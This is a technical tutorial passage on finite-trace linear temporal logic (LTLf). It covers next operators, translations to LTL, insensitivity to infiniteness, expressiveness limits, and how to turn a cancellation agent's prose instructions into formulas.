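Some reasonable instructions become contradictory on finite traces. For example, G F dock ∧ G F ¬dock tells a robot to keep returning to its dock and keep leaving it. *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* (Bauer and Haslum, 2010) gives a formula of this form as one that only endless alternation can satisfy. On a finite trace, it requires the robot to be both in the dock and out of it at the last step. For a run that ends, "keep doing this" has to become "do this at least every so many steps". For example, G(dock ∨ weak next (dock ∨ weak next dock)) requires the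 robot to be in the dock within two steps of every step, unless the run ends first.

*LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) introduces LTLf+, a logic that recovers recurrence and persistence by evaluating LTLf formulas on the finite beginnings, or prefixes, of an infinite trace. It can require a formula to hold on some prefix, every prefix, infinitely many prefixes, or all but finitely many. For example, F(last ∧ busy) is true on a prefix that ends at a busy step. Infinitely many prefixes satisfy it exactly when the server is busy infinitely often, which is G F busy in LTL. If all but finitely many satisfy it, the server eventually stays busy, which is F G busy. LTLf+ has the same expressive power as LTL, and Weinhuber and colleagues give the first procedure for translating any LTL formula into it.

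### Next at the last step

Strong next (X φ) and weak next differ only at the last step, where X φ is always false and weak next φ is always true. An infinite trace has no last step, so LTL needs only one next operator.

Negation swaps X and weak next. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) notes that the negation of weak next φ is X ¬φ, and the negation of X φ is weak next ¬φ. So ¬X a and X ¬a are not equivalent. ¬X a is true when there is no next step or when a is false at the next step, while X ¬a requires a next step where a is false. On the one-step trace {c}, ¬X p is true and X ¬p is false. On {c}, {t}, both are true. Campbell and Greenberg (2021), in *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic*, give an extreme example in which ¬X true holds exactly at the last step and X ¬true holds nowhere.

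Suppose the cancellation agent must not charge a fee directly after a cancellation. G(c → ¬X p) expresses this rule. G(c → X ¬p) is equivalent on infinite traces, but on finite traces it also requires that another step follow every cancellation. The run {v}, {k}, {c} therefore violates it, although the agent charged nothing.

G(a → X b) forbids a at the last step, because no step remains for the required b. Replacing X with weak next allows a there. LTL has only one next operator, so a formula copied from an LTL source doesn't indicate which version its author intended.

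A formula can also keep requiring further steps. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) discusses G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)), where "red" means that a red light is on. An infinite trace satisfies this formula if the light is on at every other step. A finite trace satisfies it only if the light never comes on, because each red step requires another red step two steps later, without end. With weak next in both places, the formula allows {red}, {}, {red}, as most people would expect.

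The same care is necessary when rewriting formulas. F φ is equivalent to φ ∨ X F φ, with strong next, because the run may not end before φ arrives. G φ is equivalent to φ ∧ weak next G φ, because once the run ends there is nothing left to check. With strong next, the second equivalence would fail at the last step. Here are some equivalences that hold under one reading or both:

| Equivalence | Infinite traces | Finite traces |
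|---|---|---|
| ¬F a and G ¬a | yes | yes |
| F a and a ∨ X F a | yes | yes |
| G a and a ∧ X G a | yes | no |
| ¬X a and X ¬a | yes | no |
| X(a → b) and X a → X b | yes | no |
| G X true and true | yes | no |
| G F a and F G a | no | yes |
| F G(a ∨ b) and F G a ∨ F G b | no | yes |
| F last and true | no | yes |

The row with F G(a ∨ b) follows from the collapse. On a finite trace, both sides mean that a or b holds at the last step. On an infinite trace that alternates between a and b, one of the two always holds, but neither holds at every step from some point on.

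Campbell and Greenberg use axioms to show how much of LTL's reasoning has to change for finite traces. They start from a standard set for LTL, replace next with weak next, and add one axiom that the last step eventually comes and another that nothing follows it. They prove that the resulting six temporal axioms, together with ordinary propositional logic, are enough to derive every formula valid on finite traces.

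*First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki, 2022) gives conditions under which an LTL equivalence also holds in LTLf. The conditions compare a finite trace with its infinite continuations. A finite trace satisfies G ¬d exactly when at least one continuation does, because the agent can always go on without deleting anything. It satisfies F r exactly when every continuation does, because nothing that happens later can undo a receipt. If two formulas both behave like G ¬d, or both like F r, then their equivalence on infinite traces carries over to finite ones. It can fail to carry over for a mixed pair such as ¬X p, which behaves like G ¬d, and X ¬p, which behaves like F r. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and many useful formulas, such as G(p → F r), have neither property.

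### A conversation that cannot end

Some formulas contain no X and no directly nested G and F, yet only infinite traces can satisfy them. De Giacomo and colleagues use this example:

F a ∧ G(a → F b) ∧ G(b → F a) ∧ G(¬a ∨ ¬b)

Suppose two agents exchange messages, where a is true when the first agent sends one and b is true when the second does. The formula requires that the first agent send a message at some point, that the second always answer the first, that the first always answer the second, and that they never send at the same step. The infinite trace {a}, {b}, {a}, {b}, … satisfies all four requirements.

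No finite trace does. F a requires at least one message, so a finite trace must have a last step m that contains one. Suppose the message at m is from the first agent. Then G(a → F b) requires b at m or later. No later step contains a message, so b must also be true at m, but the fourth part forbids a and b at the same step. If the message at m is from the second agent, the same argument applies with a and b exchanged.

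Without the fourth part, a finite trace could satisfy the formula only if both agents sent a message at the same step. Someone who gives two agents the rule "answer every message" has probably not noticed that any conversation between them must end in a violation. The rule needs an exception, for example that nobody has to answer a goodbye.

Even the restricted constraints of PDDL 3.0 can express this kind of contradiction. Bauer and Haslum give a pair of constraints that require p to become false sometime after it is true, and true sometime after it is false. No finite plan can satisfy both, because whatever value p has in the last state, there is no later state where it has the opposite value.

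De Giacomo and colleagues use the message formula to warn against a shortcut in software. Tools often check formulas by turning them into automata, machines that read a trace step by step. An automaton for infinite traces accepts a trace that visits an accepting state infinitely often. Some planning researchers had proposed using the same automaton for finite traces, accepting those that stop in an accepting state. For the message formula, an endless exchange keeps revisiting accepting states, so the shortcut would wrongly allow finite traces that stop in one of them, even though the correct automaton for finite traces accepts nothing.

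### Marking the end

There is a reliable way to use LTL tools for LTLf formulas. We extend the finite trace to an infinite one by adding endless steps that contain only a new proposition, end, and then translate the formula so that it ignores these extra steps. The good trace from the cancellation example becomes

{v}, {k}, {c}, {p}, {r, t}, {end}, {end}, {end}, …

Four LTL conditions pick out the infinite traces of this form:

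- ¬end: the first step is a real one.
- F end: the end eventually comes.
- G(end → X end): once the trace has ended, it stays ended.
- G(end → (¬v ∧ ¬k ∧ … ∧ ¬t)): after the end, every other proposition is false.

The translation f works through the formula from the outside in. These are the clauses from De Giacomo and colleagues:

| LTLf formula | Its translation into LTL |
|---|---|
| a | a |
| ¬φ | ¬f(φ) |
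| φ ∧ ψ | f(φ) ∧ f(ψ) |
| X φ | X(f(φ) ∧ ¬end) |
| weak next φ | X(f(φ) ∨ end) |
| φ U ψ | f(φ) U (f(ψ) ∧ ¬end) |
| F φ | F(f(φ) ∧ ¬end) |
| G φ | G(f(φ) ∨ end) |

The translation adds "and not end" to operators that require something to happen (X, U and F), so that it has to happen within the real trace. It adds "or end" to weak next and G, so that they stop requiring anything once the trace is over. In φ U ψ, φ needs no added condition, because ψ already has to hold before the end. The translation of W follows from its definition as (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

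In the end condition F(last ∧ t), last stands for ¬X true, which f translates to ¬X(true ∧ ¬end). On an infinite trace, this is the same as X end. The whole formula becomes F(X end ∧ t ∧ ¬end), which means that at some real step, the agent closes the ticket and the end comes immediately afterwards. The extended good trace satisfies this at step 5. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that, for every formula φ, a finite trace satisfies φ exactly when the extended trace satisfies f(φ).

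The first of the four conditions, ¬end, is missing from their list. Without it, the infinite trace {end}, {end}, … also qualifies, and it corresponds to an empty finite trace, which LTLf doesn't allow. For example, no non-empty trace satisfies G(k ∧ ¬k), but its translation, G((k ∧ ¬k) ∨ end), is true on that infinite trace, so a tool would report that the contradiction can be satisfied. Artale and colleagues include the condition in their version of the translation. They also show that their version doesn't need the fourth condition, because the propositions that are true after the end don't affect whether the translated formula is true.

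Some tools use a marker with the opposite meaning. Spot, a software library for automata and temporal logic, uses a proposition "alive", which is true during the real trace and false afterwards. Its documentation, Spot's *Working with LTL formulas with finite semantics*, translates (a U b) ∧ F c into

alive ∧ (a U (alive ∧ b)) ∧ F(alive ∧ c) ∧ (alive U G ¬alive)

The documentation also lists errors in two published versions of this translation. One has a misprint in the clause for U, and the other does not require "alive" to be true at the start, which is the same omission as the missing ¬end.

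Greenman and colleagues give an example that shows how much of this LTLf makes unnecessary. A philosopher sits in front of a bowl of ice cream, busy thinking. Whenever she wants to eat, she has to do so before the ice cream melts. If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, LTLf needs only one short formula:

G(wants → F eats)

In LTL, the trace continues after the ice cream has melted, so the formula needs another proposition and has four parts:

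- ¬melted ∧ F melted: the ice cream is not melted at first but eventually melts.
- G(melted → G melted): once melted, it stays melted.
- G(melted ∨ (wants → F(eats ∧ ¬melted))): until then, whenever the philosopher wants to eat, she eats before it melts.

Here "melted" plays the role of "end". The first two lines contain the marker conditions, including the one that is easy to forget, and the third is what f produces from G(wants → F eats). The LTL version is therefore the LTLf formula with the end of the trace written out by hand. The LTLf formula can be shorter because the trace ends when the ice cream melts. If the log continued after that, a philosopher who ate the ice cream only once it had melted would still satisfy the short formula.

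### Insensitivity to infiniteness

The designers of Declare used a simpler method before anyone had worked out when it was correct. According to De Giacomo and colleagues, van der Aalst and Pesic added an invisible final activity to each process model, required it to occur and then repeat forever, and left the other formulas untranslated. This method gives the correct result for only some formulas.

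De Giacomo and colleagues call a formula insensitive to infiniteness if the shortcut always works for it. More exactly, φ is insensitive if, for every finite trace, φ is true on that trace under LTLf exactly when the same φ is true under LTL on the trace extended with {end}, {end}, … To test a formula, one checks whether the following holds on every infinite trace:

(the marker conditions) → (φ ≡ f(φ))

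Any program that can decide whether an LTL formula is valid can run this test. (Here too the marker conditions should include ¬end, since otherwise even the trivial formula F true would fail.)

**G ¬d passes.** Its translation is G(¬d ∨ end). The marker conditions make d false wherever end is true, so ¬d ∨ end has the same truth value as ¬d at every step, and the two G formulas are equivalent on all extended traces. The extra steps contain no deletions, so they can't violate a prohibition on deleting.

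Without translation, **F(last ∧ t)** is false on every infinite trace, because last is false at every step. For example, the finite trace {v}, {t} satisfies the formula, but the extended trace {v}, {t}, {end}, … violates it. The translated formula is true on the extended trace.

The other ways of writing the end condition also fail. G F t is false on every extended trace, because t is false after the end. G(last → t) is true on every extended trace, because last is never true there, so an agent that never closes the ticket would satisfy it. These formulas are equivalent on finite traces, but a tool that interprets them as LTL gives them opposite truth values.

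Applied to a few more formulas from the cancellation example, the test gives these results:

| Formula | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| v | passes | it concerns only the first step |
| ¬c W k | passes | no cancellations after the end |
| G(p → F r) | passes | no fees and no receipts after the end |
| G(w → G ¬p) | passes | no withdrawals and no fees after the end |
| G(p → (r ∨ X(r ∨ X r))) | passes | a missing receipt stays missing |
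| the same deadline with weak next | fails | {p}, {t} satisfies it, but the extended trace violates it |
| G(t → last) | fails | last is never true on an infinite trace |
| G v, with v as a lasting condition | fails | v is false after the end |

Most ordinary rules pass because only a true proposition can trigger or fulfil them, and nothing is true in the extra steps except end. Formulas fail when they mention last, depend on whether a next step exists, or require something to be true at every step. De Giacomo and colleagues also prove that combining insensitive formulas with "and", "or" and "not" always gives another insensitive formula, so testing each rule separately is enough.

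When at least one proposition is true at every step of a trace, the end condition can be written without *last*. The formula F(t ∧ ¬X(v ∨ k ∨ c ∨ p ∨ r ∨ w ∨ d ∨ t)) requires that the ticket be closed at some step and that no proposition be true at the next. For such traces, this means that the ticket is closed at the last real step, and the formula gives the same verdict before and after the extension.

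Insensitivity concerns only infinite traces that end in empty steps, so an insensitive formula can still behave very differently on other infinite traces. The message formula, for example, is false on every finite trace and stays false when the trace is extended with endless empty steps, because the messages still stop. It is therefore insensitive, even though an endless exchange of messages satisfies it.

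### Which Declare patterns pass?

De Giacomo and colleagues report that all 18 Declare patterns except negation chain succession are insensitive. They checked this with NuSMV, a program that verifies LTL formulas automatically, and suggest it explains how people could confuse the two readings for years without noticing much harm.

The claim is nearly right, but alternate precedence is another exception. In their table it has the formula (¬b W a) ∧ G(b → X(¬b W a)), with strong next. Consider the trace {a}, {b}:

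- Under LTLf, the formula is false, because the strong next fails at a final b, as it did for {k}, {c} above.
- On {a}, {b}, {end}, {end}, …, step 2 does have a next step. From there on b never occurs again, so ¬b W a is true. The formula is true.

Alternate succession contains the same formula and fails on the same trace. Replacing X with weak next, as in the corrected table above, makes both patterns hold on that trace.

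The paper prints a sample NuSMV check for response that likely explains the mistake. The check puts "not end" on the current step, whereas the translation of X puts it on the next one. This doesn't affect response, because the required b has to come before the end anyway. In alternate precedence, the same error would make the translated formula true at a final b, like the untranslated one, so the check would show no difference.

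Negation chain succession does fail the test in the form they print, G(a ≡ X ¬b), but their example trace doesn't show this. They claim that {a} violates the formula and that the extended trace satisfies it. But the extended trace violates it too, because a is false and X ¬b is true at every end step. The one-step trace {b} does show the difference. It satisfies the formula under LTLf, since a and X ¬b are both false, but its extension violates the formula. Their weak-next version also fails the test, because the equivalence is still false at every end step. The corrected formula, G(a → ¬X b), passes.

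For the PDDL 3.0 constraints, De Giacomo and colleagues consider only guarded conditions, which require at least one fact to be true. Without this restriction, "sometime φ" could be true merely because the plan stopped, since a condition such as "the truck is not at the depot" is true after the end, when every fact is false. They state that all the constraints on guarded conditions except "always" are insensitive. "At end" must also be an exception, because their formula for it, last ∧ φ, is true on a one-step trace where φ holds and false on every infinite trace.

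### Repeating the last state

Planning researchers more often extend a finite trace by repeating its last state forever. Bauer and Haslum study this convention, which they call the infinite extension semantics. It fits the usual assumption in planning that only the plan's actions change anything. If a plan ends with a package at its destination, the package stays there.

The convention has the technical advantage of keeping every LTL equivalence valid, including the one between ¬X a and X ¬a, because it evaluates every formula on an infinite trace. The familiar rules for simplifying formulas therefore need no exception for the last step. Bauer and Haslum also prove that the convention gives formulas without next the same verdict as LTLf does, so G F t still works as an end condition and G v as a lasting condition.

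A formula that uses the next operator, X, can have a different truth value under LTLf than it has when the trace's last state is repeated forever. On a one-state trace, X p is false under LTLf, but if the state repeats, X p has the same truth value as p. The formula G(a → X b) ∧ G(b → X a) also shows the difference. Under LTLf, each a needs a b at the next step and each b needs an a, which is impossible at the last state, so the formula is equivalent to "neither a nor b ever occurs". If the last state repeats, the one-state trace {a, b} satisfies the formula.

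The table below compares each formula's verdict under LTLf with the verdict on the same formula, untranslated, under LTL, for both ways of extending the trace. In the first row, v means that the customer's identity is currently verified. In the other rows, all propositions are events.

| Formula and trace | LTLf | Extended with end steps | Last step repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| G v on {v}, {v, k} | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
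| G F t on {v}, {t} | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| F(last ∧ t) on {v}, {t} | satisfied | violated | violated |
| ¬F(p ∧ X F p) on {v}, {p} | satisfied | satisfied | violated |

The last row shows what goes wrong when a trace records actions. The agent charges one fee, at the last step, and the rule allows at most one. Repeating that step forever charges the fee again each time, which breaks the rule. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the last step when propositions describe the state of the world, and using end steps when they stand for actions. A package stays where it is after the plan finishes, but the agent stops acting.

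Agent logs often contain both lasting conditions and events. If a trace records that the customer's identity is verified and that the agent charges a fee, repeating the last step can duplicate the fee, and adding end steps cancels the verification. One could carry the conditions forward and set the events to false, but then someone has to sort every proposition into one group or the other. The translation f avoids the problem because it ignores everything after the end. Either way, the method assumes that the run is over, and no convention can supply the real steps missing from a log cut off mid-task.

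## What can LTLf not express?

Logicians know exactly which conditions on a finite trace LTLf can express. They are the conditions that first-order logic can express when its variables stand for steps and its basic statements are that a proposition holds at step x, or that step x comes before step y. De Giacomo and Vardi translate every LTLf formula into first-order logic. For example, G(p → F r), which requires a receipt (r) at or after every fee (p), becomes

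∀x (p(x) → ∃y (x ≤ y ∧ r(y)))

In words, for every step x with a fee there is a step y, no earlier than x, with a receipt. The other direction follows from a 1980 theorem by Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi, which implies that every first-order condition on a trace has an equivalent LTLf formula.

Another way to measure this power is to compare LTLf with regular expressions, which describe traces as patterns. The expression a; b means a step with a and then a step with b, + means "or", and * means any number of repetitions, including none. LTLf can express exactly what the star-free regular expressions can, which have no * but do have complement, an operator that turns a pattern into "any trace that does not match this pattern". Complement can replace some uses of *. For example, (¬d)* describes the traces in which no step contains d, and the LTLf formula G ¬d describes the same traces. But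 complement can't replace every use of *, so regular expressions with * can express strictly more than LTLf.

### Even lengths and repeated counts

The standard example of a condition beyond LTLf is "the trace has an even number of steps", or (true; true)* as a regular expression. To see why no formula expresses it, consider traces in which no proposition is ever true. All their steps look the same, so whether a formula is true at a step depends only on how many steps remain. Every formula turns out to have a threshold beyond which extra remaining steps make no difference:

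- A proposition is false everywhere, so its truth value never changes.
- ¬ and ∧ don't raise the threshold, and X raises it by one.
- U doesn't raise it either. Far enough from the end, φ and ψ have fixed truth values. If ψ is true, φ U ψ is true. If both are false, φ U ψ is false. If only φ is true, φ U ψ has the same truth value as at the next step, so again it stays constant.

Evenness changes with every extra step, however long the trace is, so no LTLf formula can match it.

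De Giacomo and Vardi also say that LTLf cannot express (ψ; φ)*, in which ψ and φ alternate. This is true in general, but LTLf can express it if exactly one of the two holds at each step. Suppose the agent (a) and the customer (b) take turns, with the agent going first and the customer last. Then a ∧ G(a → X b) ∧ G(b → weak next a) expresses the rule. Every trace that satisfies it has an even length, because the labels mark which steps are odd and which are even.

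For agents, the limit mainly affects rules that repeat a count indefinitely. LTLf can express "at most two fees", but not "every third refund needs a supervisor's approval" if supervisors may approve other refunds too. Similarly, an agent that can only toggle a customer's notifications and must leave the setting as it found it has to toggle an even number of times, which LTLf can't express from the toggles alone. But if the labelling also records whether notifications are on, a formula can compare the setting at the start and the end.

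### LDLf

De Giacomo and Vardi proposed linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf) to add the missing power. It has the full power of regular expressions, but keeps "and" and "not", which regular expressions lack. Its main new formula is ⟨ρ⟩φ. This is true at a step if some path that starts there and matches the expression ρ ends at a step where φ holds. The dual formula, [ρ]φ, requires φ at the end of every such path. Paths have the following parts:

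- A condition without temporal operators, such as ¬c or true, moves one step forward if it holds at the current step.
- φ? checks that φ holds, without moving.
- ρ₁; ρ₂ follows one path and then the other, and ρ₁ + ρ₂ follows either.
- ρ* repeats ρ any number of times, including none.

The LTLf operators are special cases. X φ is ⟨true⟩φ, and φ U ψ is ⟨(φ?; true)*⟩ψ, which means to check φ and move one step, as many times as necessary, to reach a point where ψ holds. In the 2013 paper, until is ⟨φ*⟩ψ, which works only if φ contains no temporal operators.

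The obvious way to express an even length is ⟨(true; true)*⟩last, but this formula means that the length is odd. On the good trace from the cancellation example, {v}, {k}, {c}, {p}, {r, t}, the path starts at step 1 and moves two steps at a time, so it can end at step 1, 3 or 5. Step 5 is the last, so the formula is true, although the trace has five steps. The problem is that each "true" is a move between steps, and a trace of n steps has only n − 1 moves. The correct formula is

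⟨true; (true; true)*⟩last

Here the path can end only at step 2 or 4 of the good trace, so the formula is false. It would be true on a trace of four steps. De Giacomo and Vardi's translation of any regular expression ρ into ⟨ρ⟩last has the same off-by-one error.

Deciding whether any trace satisfies a formula (satisfiability) is PSPACE-complete for both LTLf and LDLf, despite LDLf's extra power. A program can do it with memory that grows only polynomially with the formula, though known methods can take exponential time. The problem matters in practice because a set of rules conflicts if no trace satisfies all of them. For LTLf, Fionda and colleagues note that limiting the length of the trace makes the problem NP-complete, which most computer scientists believe is easier. Adding "and" and "not" directly to regular expressions would have made the problem far harder. Even for star-free expressions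 with complement, no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time needed to find out whether any trace matches.

### Matching receipts to fees

LTLf also can't match data, which is a more serious limit for agents' logs. The intended rule is that each fee has its own receipt, with the same booking number. G(p → F r) is too weak because it lets one receipt cover several fees. G(p → X(¬p U r)) is too strict because it requires a receipt before the next fee. An agent that handles several bookings at once might reasonably charge for bookings 17 and 18 before it sends either receipt.

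If the booking numbers are known in advance, each booking can have its own propositions and its own formula. No finite formula covers an unlimited supply of booking numbers. LDLf has the same limit because it also uses a fixed set of propositions. It can't even require equal numbers of fees and receipts, since an automaton with finitely many states can't count an unlimited number of outstanding receipts.

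Demri and Lazić, in *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata*, study a logic that can store a value and compare it with later ones. Each step has one event and one value, here a booking number. The symbol ↓ stores the current number in a register, and ↑ is true at steps with the same number. With fees and receipts in place of their letters, one of their examples becomes

G(p → ↓X(G(p → ¬↑) ∧ F(r ∧ ↑)))

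The formula requires each fee to be followed by a receipt with the same booking number, and forbids any later fee with that number. If the agent charges for booking 17, then for booking 18, and sends a receipt only for 17, the formula is false because the fee for 18 has no receipt. Without the ban on a second fee for the same booking, one receipt for booking 17 could satisfy the requirement for two fees.

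Satisfiability becomes much harder. With one register and only forward-looking operators, it is still decidable on finite traces, meaning that some program always gives the correct answer, but the time this takes can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. With a second register, or with backward-looking operators, it becomes undecidable.

Quantifiers over logged values make the rule easier to read. Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013), in *From propositional to first-order monitoring*, describe a logic designed for checking Android apps, in which an event can carry a value such as the phone number that receives a text message. In this style, the receipt rule is

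G(∀x : p(x). F r(x))

This means that for every booking number x with a fee at the current step, a receipt for x comes now or later. One receipt can still cover two fees for the same booking, so if a booking can have more than one fee, x should identify the fee instead. The quantifier ranges only over values in the trace. Bauer and colleagues point out that this rules out some policies, such as one about all phone numbers that are not in the contact list, but it also means a checker never has to try values that the trace doesn't contain.

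These quantifiers are manageable on a finished trace. Elkoussy and Perez replace each one with a separate check for every logged value, so a hundred fees need a hundred checks, and two nested quantifiers over the same hundred values need ten thousand. It is harder to determine, before the run ends, whether any continuation could still change the verdict. Bauer and colleagues show that this problem is PSPACE-complete for ordinary LTL and undecidable for their logic with quantifiers.

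### Amounts and running totals

Rules about money also need arithmetic. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (Felli, Montali and colleagues, 2022) replaces propositions with linear constraints on numbers, such as "the refund is at most 42 dollars". Constraints can also compare values at different steps. In the paper's online auction example, a bidder may be driving up the price for the seller if they raise it by at least 20 per cent some time after the previous bid. Checking this requires the prices at two consecutive steps.

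Felli and colleagues prove that if each constraint concerns a single step, a program can always determine whether a formula currently holds and whether its truth value can still change. If constraints can compare one step with the next, the problem is undecidable, because formulas can then describe a machine with two counters, which can carry out any computation.

Geatti, Gianola and Gigante (2022), in *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, show that the same comparisons account for the extra expressive power. Without them, the logic can define no pattern of true and false propositions that LTLf can't. With them, it can require P at every second step:

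x = 0 ∧ G(next x = x + 1 ∧ (x is even → P))

Here x numbers the steps from 0, which gives the formula the unlimited counting that LTLf lacks. Satisfiability is only semi-decidable for this kind of logic, meaning that a program will find a satisfying trace if there is one but may search forever if there isn't. In *Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories (Extended Version)*, Geatti, Gianola and colleagues (2023) identify a condition called finite memory under which the search always ends.

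These logics also need a definition of "the next value" at the last step. One example is the rule that an account balance never falls from one step to the next. Felli and colleagues count a comparison with a missing step as true, so the last step can't violate the rule. In *Another Look at LTL Modulo Theory over Finite and Infinite Traces*, Bombardelli, Cimatti and colleagues substitute a default value for the missing one. If the default is 0, every run that ends with a positive balance violates the rule. They recommend adding the condition `X true` so that the comparison applies only where a next step exists.

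Rules about call counts and spending limits can avoid most of these problems. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) use ordinary code to update the counters at each step and evaluate comparisons such as "the agent has made at most two transfers". The formula G(count ≤ 2) treats this comparison as a proposition, so the logic remains plain LTLf. To find conflicts between rules, Xiao and colleagues add the arithmetic facts that connect the comparisons, such as the fact that a count can't be both at most 5 and above 7.

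The same method can match receipts to fees. The code would keep a list of fees without receipts and supply a proposition u that is true whenever the list isn't empty. The rule is then F(last ∧ ¬u), meaning that no receipt is outstanding at the end. This is probably the best option for most agent logs, but it moves the difficult part of the rule into the labelling code, which someone has to check. A reader who sees only the formula can't tell whether the code matches receipts by booking number or just counts them.

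### What one run cannot show

Even with better labelling, LTLf can't express requirements that concern more than what happened in one run, such as "the customer can cancel at any time". De Giacomo and Vardi point out that LTLf can require an action's precondition to hold whenever the action occurs, but can't express that the action is possible whenever its precondition holds. If a log contains no cancellation, the customer may not have wanted to cancel, or the website may have offered no way to do so. Branching-time logics such as CTL* can express the difference because they quantify over the possible continuations from each state. Checking a formula of this kind requires a model of the system, since a log records only one continuation.

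Other requirements compare runs with each other. Suppose a company wants the fee to depend only on the customer's request, and not on the customer's nationality. Each run may look fine by itself, while two customers with the same request pay different fees. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperties for such conditions in 2008, according to *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025). HyperLTL, a logic that *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) introduced, handles them by adding quantifiers over whole traces. With i for the request and o for the fee, the rule is

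∀π ∀π′ (G(i in π ↔ i in π′) → G(o in π ↔ o in π′))

Any two runs that agree on i at every step must also agree on o at every step. *Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (2021) uses a version of HyperLTL for finite traces. Checking is more demanding than for LTLf because a monitor has to store earlier traces and check the whole growing set, as *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) explains.

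A language-model agent that samples its responses at random might violate this rule by chance. The company may then care more about the probability that the fees differ. LTLf can't express "at least 99 per cent of runs with a fee end with a receipt", although one can count how many recorded runs satisfy an LTLf formula. Formulas in probabilistic temporal logics can include such bounds. Xiao and colleagues mention one system for supervising agents that enforces rules under a probabilistic notion of satisfaction, and another that estimates the risk of a future violation from a learned model of the agent.

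LTLf also cannot rank traces as better or worse, because a trace either satisfies a formula or does not. Preference languages rank traces by which formulas they satisfy, and De Giacomo and Vardi cite several planning papers that use LTL this way. Weighted scores and reward functions assign numbers instead.

### Is a small language worth it?

One argument for LTLf is that a small language makes rules easier for people to read and for programs to check. Ease of checking is a strong reason to leave out registers and comparisons between steps, because they can make it impossible to find every conflict between rules. It is a weak reason to prefer LTLf to LDLf, since satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for both, so the case for LTLf over LDLf depends on readability. De Giacomo and Vardi themselves think that people avoid regular expressions and automata because they seem too procedural and low-level,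 and LDLf brings back part of that notation. Few rules for agents need that notation, so LTLf seems a sensible default.

The price is that some everyday requirements have only rough substitutes in LTLf:

| Requirement | A substitute that LTLf can express | What the substitute misses |
|---|---|---|
| The customer can always reach a human | Whenever the customer asks for a human, one eventually joins | Customers who never find out how to ask |
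| Nationality makes no difference to the fee | The agent never looks up the customer's nationality | An agent that infers nationality from a name |
| The agent almost always sends a receipt | Every fee has a receipt | Whether violations are rare or common across runs |
| The agent asks as few questions as possible | The agent asks at most three questions | The difference between no questions and three |

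## How does a person turn an everyday description into a correct formula?

Most rules for agents start out as prose. Suppose a company gives its cancellation agent these instructions:

> Verify the customer's identity first. Cancel the booking only if the customer has confirmed. After cancelling, charge the fee unless the customer has withdrawn consent, and send a receipt for every charge. Keep the customer's record until they withdraw consent. Finish by closing the ticket.

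To translate an everyday description into LTLf, we first split it into single requirements, choose the propositions, and decide what the ambiguous words mean. We then pick a pattern for each requirement, decide how to handle the boundary and final steps, and join the formulas with "and".

### From a paragraph to nine formulas

The "and" in the third sentence makes it easy to split the fee from the receipt. But "After cancelling, charge the fee unless the customer has withdrawn consent" still contains several requirements, which we find only by asking what each word means.

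The eight propositions from the cancellation example cover everything in the paragraph. They all mark events, while "has confirmed" and "has withdrawn consent" describe lasting conditions, so the formulas must track whether k or w has occurred. We also assume that each message and each tool call gets its own step, so at most one event happens per step, except that the agent can send a receipt and close the ticket in the same step.

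Then come the ambiguous words, which are really questions for whoever wrote the instructions.

**"First"** could mean step 1, or it could mean before the agent does anything that matters. The log probably starts with a greeting, so we choose the second reading and forbid cancellations, fees and deletions until the agent has verified the customer.

The rule "cancel only if the customer confirms" makes confirmation necessary for a cancellation. It doesn't require the agent to cancel once the customer confirms, as "if" would, although people often say "only if" when they mean both.

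**"After"** can mean that every cancellation leads to a fee, that no fee comes before a cancellation, or both. We assume both, with no deadline. In a study of how people understand LTL, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) taught students a modelling language that used "after" as its name for X. Some students wrote "after" between two conditions, as in English, and the software accepted the result as a formula with a different meaning. In the last round of the study, the researchers called the operator "next_state" instead.

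**"Unless"** means that the agent does not have to charge a customer who has withdrawn consent. Here it almost certainly also means that the agent must not charge that customer, which requires a separate formula.

**"Until"** has two everyday readings, which *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues) illustrates with a robot. "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" doesn't imply that the robot leaves as soon as the battery is full. "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination" suggests that the motor then stops. The U and W operators don't specify whether the left-hand condition stays true once the right-hand one holds, so the motor sentence needs on U (¬on ∧ destination). "Keep the customer's record until they withdraw consent" seems closer to the motor sentence, so we assume the agent must delete the record once consent is withdrawn.

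**"Finish by"** gives the agent's last act here, but in "finish by noon" it sets a deadline.

With these answers, each requirement fits a pattern from the earlier tables or a small variation on one:

| Instruction | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Verify first | (¬c ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬d) W v | No cancellation, fee or deletion before verification |
| Cancel only if confirmed | ¬c W k | No cancellation before confirmation |
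| After cancelling, charge the fee | ¬p W c | No fee before a cancellation |
| | F w ∨ G(c → F p) | A fee follows every cancellation, unless the customer withdraws consent |
| Unless consent is withdrawn | G(w → G ¬p) | No fee once the customer withdraws consent |
| A receipt for every charge | G(p → F r) | A receipt follows every fee |
| Keep the record until consent is withdrawn | ¬d W w | No deletion before a withdrawal |
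| | G(w → F d) | A deletion follows every withdrawal |
| Finish by closing the ticket | F(last ∧ t) | The agent closes the ticket at the final step |

The boundary steps cause little difficulty because our labelling never puts a confirmation and a cancellation, or a withdrawal and a fee, in the same step. If it did, we would have to choose between the strict and non-strict versions of these rules. Any fee, receipt or deletion required of the agent must happen by the final step of the run, even if the customer hangs up.

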